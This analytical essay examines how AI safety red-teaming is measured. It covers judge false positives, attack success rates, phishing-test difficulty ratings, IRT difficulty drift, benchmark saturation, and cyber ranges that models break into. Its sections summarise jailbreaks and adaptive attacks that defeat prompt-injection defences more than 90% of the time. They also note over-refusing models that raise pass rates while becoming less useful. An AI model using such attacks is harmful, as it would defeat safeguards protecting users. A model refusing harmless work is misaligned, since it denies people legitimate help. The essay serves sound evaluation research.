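The judge's error rates can be calculated from the published figures in Chouldechova and colleagues' case of two equally vulnerable systems. When α is 0.5, an accuracy of 0.8 means TPR − FPR is 0.6, and TPR + FPR is twice the expected ASR.

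| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and reporting that the judge is "80% accurate" on both systems would not reveal it. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge scored a jailbreak as succeeding 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

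If a tester knows both error rates for a system, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction becomes unreliable as the two error rates get closer, because a small mistake in either one then has a large effect. If they are equal, the judge flags successful and failed attacks equally often, and the ASR contains no information about α.

False positives distort measured success rates most when models are safe. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that accept audio, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe, an FPR of 13.7%, and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones, a TPR of 98.4%. With those error rates, two models with true attack success rates of 2% and 10% would have expected ASRs of 15.4% and 22.2%, so the second model's ASR would be only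 about 1.4 times the first's, although its true rate is five times as high.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) suggests multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are really harmful) as a simpler correction for judges that flag too much. This removes the false positives but doesn't account for harmful responses the judge missed. Precision also depends on how many attacks succeed, so a tester has to measure it again for each system. The judge in *SARSteer* had a precision of 81% on the labelled sample, where 37% of responses were unsafe, but its precision would be only about 13% on the model with a true rate of 2%. Applying the 81% figure to that model would give a corrected rate of 12.5%, about six times the true rate.

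*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse errors. Of 6,642 responses to attacks, all flagged as harmful by one automated judge, people considered only 1,437 harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. That result probably overstates how bad judges are in general, because the sample left out every response the first judge had passed as safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But it does suggest that judges are unreliable on the cases that determine a reported ASR.

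Repeated attempts make the problem worse because each one is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 63% of goals after 100 attempts each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries many random variations of each request had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after correction for precision.

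This also casts some doubt on Chouldechova and colleagues' finding that plain requests succeeded on 83% of prompts within 50 attempts. A judge with a false positive rate of 3.5% would produce that figure even if no attempt had succeeded. Nothing shows that their judge was this unreliable on those prompts, and they assume a perfect judge in that part of their argument. But the judge needs to be checked before anyone treats the result as a measure of danger.

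Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, choose estimands that support the intended comparison, and check that complying with each prompt would meet the success criteria. They also recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, since the two-system example shows that using the same judge everywhere is not enough.

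### Looking for a single failure

Much red-teaming doesn't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that aims to show that a failure is possible or to discover unanticipated kinds of failure. For example, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. One working jailbreak was enough to show that a system could be jailbroken, so the Institute didn't need to know how often real attackers would try something similar.

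This kind of search still needs success criteria, because an answer to a harmless question does not count as a discovery. An unsuccessful search may only mean that the red-teamers stopped too early.

A success rate calculated from a search for weaknesses can be misleading because it depends on when the red-teamer stops. Suppose a red-teamer finds a weakness on the tenth attempt. If they stop there, the success rate is 10%. If they go on to try 90 variations and all of them work, it is 91%, even though the system is the same.

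### Who chooses the threats?

The goal distribution is the hardest part of the threat model to justify. For common kinds of misuse, a developer can sample harmful requests from its own records. But outsiders usually can't check those records, and the requests partly reflect the safeguards in place at the time. People may stop asking for things the system always refuses, and attackers may switch to whatever still works.

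Records are even less useful for rare attacks. If one request in ten million comes from a group trying to build a biological weapon, a sample of a million requests has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. An attack that nobody has tried yet won't appear in any records, so someone has to decide how much weight to give it.

That decision can determine which system looks safer. Suppose one system complies with 2% of fraud requests and 20% of weapons requests, while another complies with 10% and 5%. The first has the lower overall rate only if weapons requests make up less than about 35% of the total. A developer could therefore choose a mix that favours its own system. The mix wouldn't change which system looks safer if one did better on both kinds of request.

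An average may also be the wrong quantity to estimate, because attackers don't choose their goals at random. If a system never fails on nine goals and always fails on a tenth, its average failure rate is 10%, but an attacker who would accept any of the ten can succeed every time after finding the weak one. A threat model for that attacker should use the highest failure rate across the goals.

Evaluators also choose what counts as a successful attack. If they use a company's usage policy to decide, the company can lower its ASR by permitting more, without changing the model. OpenAI has revised its policy several times since Chu and colleagues published their prompts, so the same responses could be violations under one version and acceptable under another.

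Voudouris and colleagues offer a way to avoid committing to one distribution. They object that red-teaming samples a tiny set of conditions chosen because they might cause failure, so it can't distinguish a model that misbehaves only under contrived provocation from one that misbehaves in many ordinary situations. They propose that testers decide in advance which conditions might matter, such as how urgent the user's need appears or whether anyone seems to be monitoring the conversation, then vary those conditions systematically and record how the probability of unsafe behaviour changes. Readers with different views about likely threats could all use the same results.

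Voudouris and colleagues would also use this approach where direct testing is too dangerous. A tester would measure behaviour on harmless tasks that share important features with the dangerous one, then extrapolate, much as engineers can estimate a material's strength without breaking it. The researchers acknowledge that finding these shared features is the main scientific challenge, and that AI research has no mature theory of which conditions matter.

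Without such a theory, testers can leave out the condition that matters most. In *PropensityBench*, for example, renaming the forbidden tool affected o4-mini far more than all twelve levels of pressure did. Real attackers will look for conditions like that one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends that researchers also map what they can't measure. For rare or unknown attacks, a tester can compare two systems under the same stated assumptions, but the resulting rates don't forecast how often real attacks will succeed.

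## Do difficulty ratings predict behaviour? Evidence from phishing tests

Phishing exercises can directly test difficulty ratings, because employers have recorded how tens of thousands of people responded to test emails. If a rating works, emails rated as harder should draw more clicks.

The first check of the Phish Scale used click data from NIST's own staff. Steves and colleagues rated the difficulty of seven emails from past phishing exercises and compared the ratings with the click rates.

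| Email | Recipients | Cues | Alignment | Rating | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the director | 64 | 7 | High | Very difficult | 49.3% |
| Warning about forbidden websites | 73 | 14 | High | Very difficult | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | 73 | 8 | High | Very difficult | 20.5% |
| Voicemail notice | 69 | 11 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 11.6% |
| Valentine's e-card | 4,977 | 13 | Low | Moderately to least difficult | 11.0% |
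| Order confirmation | 66 | 18 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 9.1% |
| Security token alert | 5,024 | 12 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 8.7% |

The three "very difficult" emails drew the three highest click rates. If the ratings had nothing to do with clicking, that would happen only one time in 35. But the same click rates had helped to set the cue bands, so the match is partly built in and isn't an independent test of the ratings. If the "some" band had ended at 13 cues instead of 14, the warning about forbidden websites would have been rated only moderately difficult. If "few" had run up to 11 cues, the voicemail notice, which had a click rate of 11.6%, would have been rated very difficult.

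In these seven results, alignment alone sorts the emails by click rate just as well as alignment and cue count together. Every email with high alignment drew clicks from more than 20% of recipients, and every other email from less than 12%. The order confirmation had 18 cues and the security token alert had 12, yet their click rates were almost the same. However, practitioners found alignment harder to score than cues.

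Five of the emails also went to fewer than 75 people each. The invoice email's click rate of 20.5% is 15 clicks out of 73, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 31%. The interval for the voicemail notice is 6% to 21%, so the two emails' true click rates may not differ. The rates for the top two emails are also uncertain because their published click counts don't match their stated audiences. The three other click rates in NIST's presentation, 3.2%, 4.8% and 19.4%, can't be used in the test because they have no difficulty ratings.

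### A test on 12,511 employees

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) ran a much larger test at a US financial technology firm. Two of the firm's security staff independently rated each email template, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Of the 12,511 employees tested, 6,023 watched training videos, 6,026 watched the videos and did interactive exercises, and 462 received no training, as a control group. Each employee then received one email, chosen at random from 19 templates.

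Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Rozema and Davis describe this as the first large-scale validation of the Phish Scale.

Difficulty doubled the click rate but explained only 0.7% of the variance in clicking, mainly because clicking is rare. Even among people who received a hard email, 85% didn't click, so knowing the difficulty level doesn't help much in predicting what one person will do. A security team that compares average rates can reasonably give more weight to the doubling.

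The two results aren't quite consistent, though. Given the number of emails at each level, rates of 7.0%, 8.7% and 15.0% should explain about 1.5% of the variance, twice the reported figure. This may be because the published rates average the three training groups equally, which would give the 462 untrained employees as much weight as 6,000 trained ones. The gap between easy and hard emails was more than nine points wider in the untrained group. If the rates were averaged this way, the gap for the other 96% of employees was closer to five points than eight.

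### What the labels measured

A bigger problem is that the labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" don't follow from the cue counts and alignment scores that Rozema and Davis publish for 18 of the templates. The last column here shows the ratings that NIST's table gives for some of those scores, treating alignment scores of 1, 2 and 3 as weak, medium and strong.

| Template | Label in the study | Cues | Alignment | Rating under NIST's table |
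|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undelivered email (Google version) | Easy | 16 | Strong | Moderately difficult |
| Mobile device restricted | Medium | 16 | Strong | Moderately difficult |
| Performance review | Hard | 16 | Strong | Moderately difficult |
| Excel attachment | Easy | 14 | Medium | Moderately difficult |
| Word attachment | Hard | 14 | Medium | Moderately difficult |
| Undelivered email (Office version) | Easy | 13 | Strong | Very difficult |
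| Software vulnerabilities (Office version) | Hard | 18 | Weak | Least difficult |

Three templates with identical scores have three different labels. Rozema and Davis describe their hard emails as having few cues and high alignment, but every template on the list has at least 13 cues. Under NIST's table, two of the eight templates labelled easy would be very difficult. None of the seven labelled hard would be very difficult, and two would be least difficult.

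Either the published scores contain errors or the raters relied on something else, such as their general experience of what fools people. In the second case, the study suggests that security staff can predict which emails will draw more clicks, but this would validate their judgement, not the Phish Scale. If the scores are right, the results may even count against the scale, since the emails that drew the most clicks were not the ones it would rate as hardest.

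The small number of templates also limits the result. The study had 12,511 employees but only 18 or 19 emails, and the claim is about emails. If one hard template was unusually convincing for a reason unrelated to its rating, sending it to another thousand people would measure its click rate more precisely but wouldn't show whether hard emails in general draw more clicks. The three medium templates on the list all give nearly the same message, that the employee's device has lost access, so the medium level in effect tests one idea. Rozema and Davis don't publish a click rate for each template, so readers can't tell whether the hard ones consistently drew more clicks or whether one or two of them produced the whole gap.

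### Did training help with the hard emails?

Training had no significant overall effect. Trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained ones 9.8%. But the control group had only 462 people, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower among trained staff to one 3.5 points higher. This comparison could easily have missed a small benefit, so it doesn't support the title's claim that training does not work.

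Rozema and Davis also tested whether the effect of training depended on the difficulty of the email. They report "no statistically significant interaction" for clicks, but give a p-value of 0.014, which is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. They also describe two parts of the same result as significant: the difference between hard and easy emails was 9.7 points smaller after the videos (p = 0.002) and 9.1 smaller after the videos and exercises (p = 0.004). They may have used a stricter threshold, but they don't state one.

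If the interaction is real, training reduced clicks on hard emails and increased them on easy ones, and the two effects cancelled out in the average. A company that tested its staff only with easy emails would then conclude that its training did harm. However, the evidence for the interaction is weak, and the study leaves the question open. If the control group received the same mix of emails as everyone else, only about 170 untrained people got a hard email, spread over seven templates. The p-values were also calculated as if every employee were an independent observation, without accounting for the small number of emails.

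### Ten lures and one workforce

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues measured how much failure rates vary when the workforce stays the same, though they didn't rate the emails' difficulty. UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly campaigns during 2023. The emails used ten lures (stories meant to get the recipient to click), and an employee failed by clicking the link.

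Failure rates ranged from 1.82% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.80% for one about vacation policy. Even lures on similar subjects differed greatly. A message about open enrollment, the period when US employees choose their benefits, fooled 7.62% of recipients, a quarter of the rate for the vacation message. More than 14,000 people received each message, so chance can't explain the gap. A rater who went by subject alone would have put the two emails in the same category, since both were about benefits.

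Random assignment made it possible to separate the effect of the lure from that of training. Four groups saw one of four kinds of training page whenever they clicked, and a control group saw only an ordinary error page. These are the results for five of the ten lures:

| Lure | Untrained staff who failed | Trained staff who failed (average of four groups) | Reduction with training |
|---|---|---|---|
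| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% | −0.3 points |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.1% | 2.3 points |
| Open enrollment | 9.0% | 6.8% | 2.2 points |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% | 2.9 points |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.3 points |

Training reduced failures by an average of 1.7 points across all ten lures. This reduction was statistically significant but much smaller than the 29-point range between lures. Rozema and Davis's control group was too small to rule out an effect of this size, so the two studies don't conflict on the overall effect of training.

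Ho and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that training helps mainly with hard emails. The reductions were −0.3 and 2.3 points for the two easiest lures, and 2.9 and 0.3 points for the two hardest.

The effect was small partly because few people took in the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and less than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between failing a phishing test and how recently an employee had completed the separate annual security course.

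The spread between lures also gives a rough way to judge whether chance could explain the 8-point gap between the eight easy and seven hard templates among Rozema and Davis's 18 listed templates. Ho and colleagues' ten failure rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the firm's templates varied that much for reasons unrelated to their labels, the gap would have a standard error of about 5 points, and one of 8 points would turn up by chance roughly one time in seven. If the templates varied only half as much, the same gap would be about three standard errors and fairly convincing.

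### Why a falling click rate may mean easier emails

Suppose UC San Diego Health had sent the vacation email in January and the open enrollment email in December, with a year of training in between. Based on the table, the failure rate would have fallen 24 points among trained staff, from 30.8% to 6.8%, and 22 points among untrained staff, from 31.0% to 9.0%. The untrained staff's rate would have fallen because the second email was easier to spot, so training could account for only two of the 24 points. A security chief who reported only the trained staff's results could still present the whole fall as a success for training.

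Two earlier field studies, by Kumaraguru and colleagues and by Hillman and colleagues, found that failure rates fell over time. Ho and colleagues object that neither study had a true control group of untrained people, so weaker lures rather than training could have produced the decline.

A chief who wanted a bigger training budget could do the reverse, sending the enrollment email first and the vacation email later.

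A low failure rate in any one month is also a poor guide to how many people an attacker could eventually fool. In the first month, 9.7% of UC San Diego Health's employees failed. By the eighth, 56% had failed at least once, though only 9.8% had failed three times or more. The average failure rate was about 13% per email, and employees received about seven and a half emails each. If everyone had been equally likely to click, the formula for repeated attempts on a model gives about 64% failing at least once. The actual figure is somewhat lower, so some people are more prone to clicking than others, but the risk isn't confined to a few careless employees.

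### What critics say about click rates

Click rates are the standard measure in simulated phishing. *Phishing your staff*, from CREST, a UK centre for research on security threats, reports that 88% of organisations measure them.

"You can get any result you want by adjusting the emails," a researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in a blog post quoted in ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests*. She advised anyone who sees a vast improvement to ask how the organisation designed the test, because the emails were probably too obvious. The hospital data support her point. With the same staff, a chief would report a failure rate below 2% by using only the two account lures and about 30% by using only the vacation and dress code lures. Rozema and Davis similarly warn that a firm with a target of around 2% may reach it by sending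 emails much easier to spot than real attacks.

Security software often opens the links in an email to check them, and the testing platform may record this as a click by the recipient. In two of the early months at UC San Diego Health, a faulty setting let this happen with Microsoft's software in some campaigns, so Ho and colleagues deleted every click from a Microsoft network address. They also excluded two groups for a month each because Microsoft's filter had quarantined nearly all of their test emails, which would have made their click rates misleadingly low.

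Rozema and Davis acknowledge that scanners may have added false clicks, but say that the large sample reduces the problem. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not reduce a bias that affects every email. If scanners opened 3% of links at every difficulty level, the true click rates would be about 4% for easy emails and 12% for hard ones, making hard emails three times as effective as easy ones rather than twice. An AI judge that flags safe responses distorts results in the same way. If scanners opened links in some templates more often than in others, they could also create a difference in click rates where none existed.

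Click rates can also overstate how often an attack would succeed. NIST's security token email led to a page that asked for login details. Only 24% of the people who clicked entered anything, or 2.1% of everyone who received the email. An attacker who wants passwords needs people to enter them, though one whose page installs malicious software may need only the click.

### When clicking decides who gets trained

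Many organisations show a training page only to people who click on a test phishing email, then check whether those people's records improve. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method is flawed. The study analysed 17 campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020.

Employees who had clicked on one phishing email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. People who click once are probably more likely to click again anyway, because of their jobs, habits or workload, so the gap doesn't show that the training page they saw after clicking made them worse.

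Estimates of how a click and its training page affect the chance of clicking next time depend heavily on the statistical method. One common method gave a reduction of 8.8 points, while a simple model with no adjustment for differences between people gave an increase of 11.6. Hydari and colleagues reject the first result as a known artefact of that method when each person has only about ten observations. Their own estimates range from an increase of 1.4 points to one of 7.1.

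They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between employees. This holds at the lower end of their range, where about seven eighths of the unadjusted 11.6 points disappears, but at the upper end more than half remains. The study also had no group that clicked without seeing a page, so it can't separate the effect of the page from that of having clicked. UC San Diego Health's error page solves this problem.

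Hydari and colleagues also found that difficulty depends partly on the person. They recorded the persuasion tactics each email used, such as authority, urgency or curiosity. Having clicked before raised the chance of clicking the next email by about 4 percentage points when it shared none of the previous email's tactics, and by about 11 when the tactics were identical. An email seems to be harder for someone who has already fallen for a similar one, which a single rating for the whole workforce can't reflect.

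### What reports add

Click rates also don't measure how many employees report the email to their security team. The reporting rate does, as a share of recipients. Reporting is useful because one report can be enough for the team to remove a real phishing email from everyone's inbox.

Suppose 5% of the people in one department click the link in a phishing email and nobody reports it. In a second department, 10% click, but 30% report the email within minutes. The first department has the lower click rate, but the second may be safer because its reports let the security team act before most people have read the message.

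For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) ran a 15-month phishing experiment with 14,773 employees at a company that had added a reporting button to its email program. Employees reported thousands of suspicious emails from hundreds of real phishing campaigns that nobody had seen before. They reported the simulated emails quickly enough to suggest that a company could detect a new campaign within a few minutes of its launch. They kept reporting throughout the study, and the security team's workload stayed manageable. However, employees who were offered a voluntary training page after failing a test became more susceptible to phishing.

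At Rozema and Davis's firm, 9.6% of recipients reported the email, and the median report came 21 minutes after the email was sent. For 17 templates that received both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click about half the time. Clicks and reports were almost equally common, so this is roughly what one would expect if they also came equally fast. A security team would need to act very quickly on a report to prevent the first click, though it could still prevent later ones.

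Reporting protects large groups far better than small ones. If each recipient independently has a 9.6% chance of reporting an email, the chance of at least one report is over 99% when 50 people receive it but only 40% when five do. A company with a high reporting rate could still miss an attack on a few people in its finance department.

The NCSC's guide for organisations, *Phishing attacks*, recommends counting reports as well as clicks. It also warns that people who fear punishment won't report their mistakes promptly, if at all. An organisation that punishes clicking may therefore lower its click rate but also lose reports that would have warned it of attacks. This is plausible, but CREST cautions that some of the claims about simulated phishing damaging trust and reporting had not been tested directly.

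Reporting rates need the same care as click rates, because a more convincing email will probably get fewer reports. A security chief could therefore also raise the reporting rate by sending obvious fakes.

### How to make click rates useful

Most of these criticisms are about how organisations use click rates, and better-designed simulations can address several of them. NPSA's *Don't take the bait* (2017), a guide written with the University of Bath, recommends planning simulations around specific questions and running them systematically, so that organisations can compare results over time and across groups.

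One simple design uses two emails and two randomly chosen halves of the staff. In January, half A gets the vacation email and half B gets the enrollment email. In June they swap. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Vacation email | Enrollment email | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% (half A) | 8% (half B) | 19% |
| June | 26% (half B) | 6% (half A) | 16% |

The average falls by three points. A change in the emails can't explain the fall, because both months used the same two emails and nobody received the same one twice. Looking at only one half would have been misleading, since half A would have appeared to improve by 24 points and half B to get worse by 18. The organisation would still need an untrained group to know whether training caused the fall, because a phishing scandal in the news or gossip about the January test could also lower the average. It would also have to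 filter out scanner clicks and count reports separately.

This design doesn't require anyone to rate the emails. Ratings are more useful when a shared test is impossible, for example when two companies that used different emails want to compare results.

The evidence supports using ratings to describe a test but not to correct its results. In Rozema and Davis's study, hard emails had a click rate of 15.0%, well below the 20% or more that Steves and colleagues expected for very difficult emails. The medium emails' rate of 8.7% was just below the range expected for moderately difficult ones. Subtracting an expected rate from the actual one would therefore mostly measure errors in the expectation. Reporting each email's rating next to its click rate avoids this and lets readers see how much click rates vary among emails with the same rating.

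### Telling phish from real mail

Even in a well-controlled phishing test, the click rate doesn't measure how employees treat genuine email. Someone who never clicks on links will pass every test, but may also miss invoices, meeting requests and messages from customers.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general tendency to say "yes". Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) applied it to phishing in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*. The method uses the hit rate H, the share of phishing emails a person treats as suspicious, and the false alarm rate F, the share of genuine emails they treat as suspicious.

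In the standard version, every email gives the reader some feeling of suspicion. Phishing emails produce more of it on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The reader treats an email as a phish if the feeling passes a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. A larger d′ means that the person is better at telling phish from real mail. The threshold is

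c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

and a lower c means that the person is more suspicious of everything.

Suppose training halves a department's click rate from 20% to 10%, and for simplicity count every email that someone doesn't click as one they found suspicious. The improvement could come about in two very different ways:

| | Phish treated as suspicious (H) | Genuine mail treated as suspicious (F) | d′ | c |
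|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| After, if staff are only more suspicious | 90% | 34% | 1.68 | −0.44 |
| After, if staff are better at telling the difference | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The click rate is the same in the last two rows, but an employee who gets 50 genuine emails a day would wrongly distrust 17 of them in one case and five in the other. The NCSC's guide notes that nobody could examine every email in depth and still get their work done. A language model that refuses harmless requests can likewise improve its pass rate while becoming less useful.

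The theory can also be used to compare the difficulty of two emails without data on genuine mail. If the same staff receive both and are equally suspicious each time, F is the same for both and cancels out. Under that assumption, the failure rates at UC San Diego Health imply that d′ was about 0.93 lower for the vacation email than for the enrollment email. Comparing two departments, or one department before and after training, does require data on genuine mail, because people's thresholds may differ.

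Ordinary phishing exercises don't measure F, though a security team could roughly estimate it from the genuine emails that staff report by mistake. H is also less certain than it looks, because people who never saw an email count as having resisted it. At Hydari and colleagues' university, the tracking software recorded only 35% of test emails as opened. Such software misses some openings, for example when an email program blocks images, but many of the employees who "passed" probably never made a decision about the email.

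## Does a scenario stay equally hard for the next model?

Rozema and Davis's labels described how hard 19 emails were for one firm's staff in one exercise. But AI testers would like to calibrate a scenario on this year's models and use that calibration to interpret next year's results. That works only if the scenario's difficulty stays the same across models and over time.

A scenario's failure rate can change from one model to the next, but its difficulty relative to the other scenarios must stay the same. If models become safer, they should fail less often on every scenario, and a good test will show it. In the terms of item response theory (IRT), a model's ability θ can rise while each scenario's difficulty b stays fixed. Suppose one scenario is two units harder than another. A safer model will pass both more often, but the gap in difficulty should still be two units. If the gap has vanished,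 the harder scenario's difficulty has changed for some reason other than a general gain in safety, and its old label is wrong.

### More than one kind of safety

Using a single scale means assuming that the same models do well on every kind of scenario. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden abilities that could explain the correlations among many scores. They applied it to 134 models, each with a separate θ on each of eight benchmarks, to see how many abilities would reproduce the correlations.

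One ability is too few to explain the differences between models. It explained 47% of the variance, while two explained 69% and three explained 77%. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 is the usual minimum, two abilities scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97. The researchers chose three, though one version of a standard test supported two, and they concede that their data can't clearly decide between them.

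| Ability | Benchmarks that reflect it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (all harmful requests), and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The third ability may be partly an artefact of how responses are judged. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks whose judge searches responses for set phrases, which could make their scores move together. AdvBench also consists of harmful requests, so one would expect to find it in the first row.

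The first row is better supported, and it is the hardest to reconcile with a single difficulty scale. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so a difficulty scale for harmful requests should carry over fairly well between them. But both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77, which shows a strong trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

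A strict model might handle 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones correctly, while a lenient model handles 70% and 90%. Harmless requests are harder than harmful ones for the strict model but easier for the lenient one, so any ranking of the two kinds by difficulty will be wrong for one of the models. The ranking may also go out of date. If developers respond to complaints about needless refusals by making their next models more lenient, harmless requests will become easier and harmful ones harder.

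Correlations of that size mean that strictness accounts for roughly 45 to 60% of the variation in how models handle the harmless requests, so a model can still do well on both. A tester who keeps a separate scale for each ability can see when that happens.

Separate scales still don't make a scenario equally hard for every model at the same ability level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models, out of 8,911 possible pairs, whose abilities a 40-item test could not distinguish on any benchmark. The typical pair of these 41 still got different results on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the suite. Noise accounts for some of these disagreements, but only about 320 of them if TruthfulQA was the only benchmark with very unsteady results.

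So a 50% chance of passing an item under IRT may often mean that half the models at that ability level reliably pass it and the other half reliably fail. A difficulty value that is accurate for the pool of models can therefore be far off for the next one.

### How a scenario gets easier while the model stays the same

Publishing a test set is one way its scenarios can become easier for the next model. Once the prompts are on the web, they can end up in that model's training data, perhaps next to a discussion of how a safe model should respond. The model may then handle those prompts well because it was trained on them.

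A developer can produce the same effect without ever seeing the test, by training on similar attacks. Suppose half of a test's scenarios involve a fake emergency, and a model passes 40% of those and 80% of the rest, for a score of 60%. The developer notices that users exploit fake emergencies and trains the model on thousands of examples. It now passes 95% of the fake-emergency scenarios, and its score rises to 87.5%. The training was worthwhile because users are now better protected against fake emergencies. But the model is no safer against anything else, and the label "hard" no longer fits the fake-emergency scenarios.

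A change in score doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures therefore fell almost fivefold in one generation. This could reflect general robustness, learning of the kinds of jailbreak in the set, or some of both. New attacks would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes retesting jailbreaks found in earlier periods, which checks that they stay fixed, and running new rounds of automated attacks, which are needed to find others.

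### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Defences built around a model can also fit the known attacks too closely. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Testers commonly get such results by reusing a fixed set of attacks that worked on some earlier model when published.

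Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt. Their automated attacks generate a prompt, score the result and revise the prompt in a loop. For each defence, the researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to beat it. They also ran a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two of the defences add instructions or markers to keep the model's attention on the user's real task. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a defence that trains the model on examples of known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of the four separate filters that scan text for signs of an attack, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let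 through 71%.

The fixed attacks had once been hard, since they had succeeded against real models. A tester who still labeled them hard would have concluded that a model with a 2% failure rate on them was very safe.

The attacker also changed between the 2% and 96% results, so the jump doesn't measure how stale the fixed attacks had become. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and say they wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. An attacker with little computing power would do worse. Each defence also had its own tests, so the figures are not a sound basis for ranking them. Still, the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, which rules out a lenient judge as the explanation for the jump. The same kinds of attack worked on models with instruction-based defences and on those models without them,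 which suggests that these defences blocked particular prompts and little else.

The difficulty of adaptive attacks also varies. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time. The competition's result depends on who entered, and next year's search programs will be better than this year's. Because the prompts change with each model, a tester can't assign a difficulty to their text and can at most hold the attacker's method and budget constant.

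### Saturated tests

Safety benchmarks have saturated at very different speeds. Most of the models that Spagliardi and colleagues studied scored above 95% on Anthropic's 2022 red-team prompts. Only 19 of 77 scored that high on HarmBench, from 2024, and none did on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench or the biology part of WMDP.

Unusually, a model passes an item on the biology test by answering it incorrectly, because the questions cover knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. As models learn more biology, they will tend to pass fewer items unless developers remove the knowledge or train the models to withhold it. The same items can therefore get harder over time even if a model's willingness to help an attacker doesn't change.

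Refreshing a test of hacking skill can quickly bring the differences back. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post about the model's published results, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but only 39.0% when OpenAI then used a version rebuilt from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

The 61-point drop may have occurred because the older vulnerabilities and their fixes were in the training data, or because the newer vulnerabilities are harder to exploit. Testing an older model whose training ended before either set became public could help separate these explanations. If that model did equally well on both sets, the newer model's drop would more likely be due to its familiarity with the older set.

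A wide spread of difficulty also delays saturation, because models that solve the easy items can still fail the hard ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems, grouped by predicted difficulty and meant to track models as they advance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, leaving 140 unsolved.

### Zero Energy

A test is also saturated when every model fails it. This has been true of several of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. "Hard" here means hard for the attacking model to complete, so a range that becomes easy is bad news.

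Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, was for a time too hard for any model to finish. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. On an easier range, The Last Ones, that version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version before it. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five.

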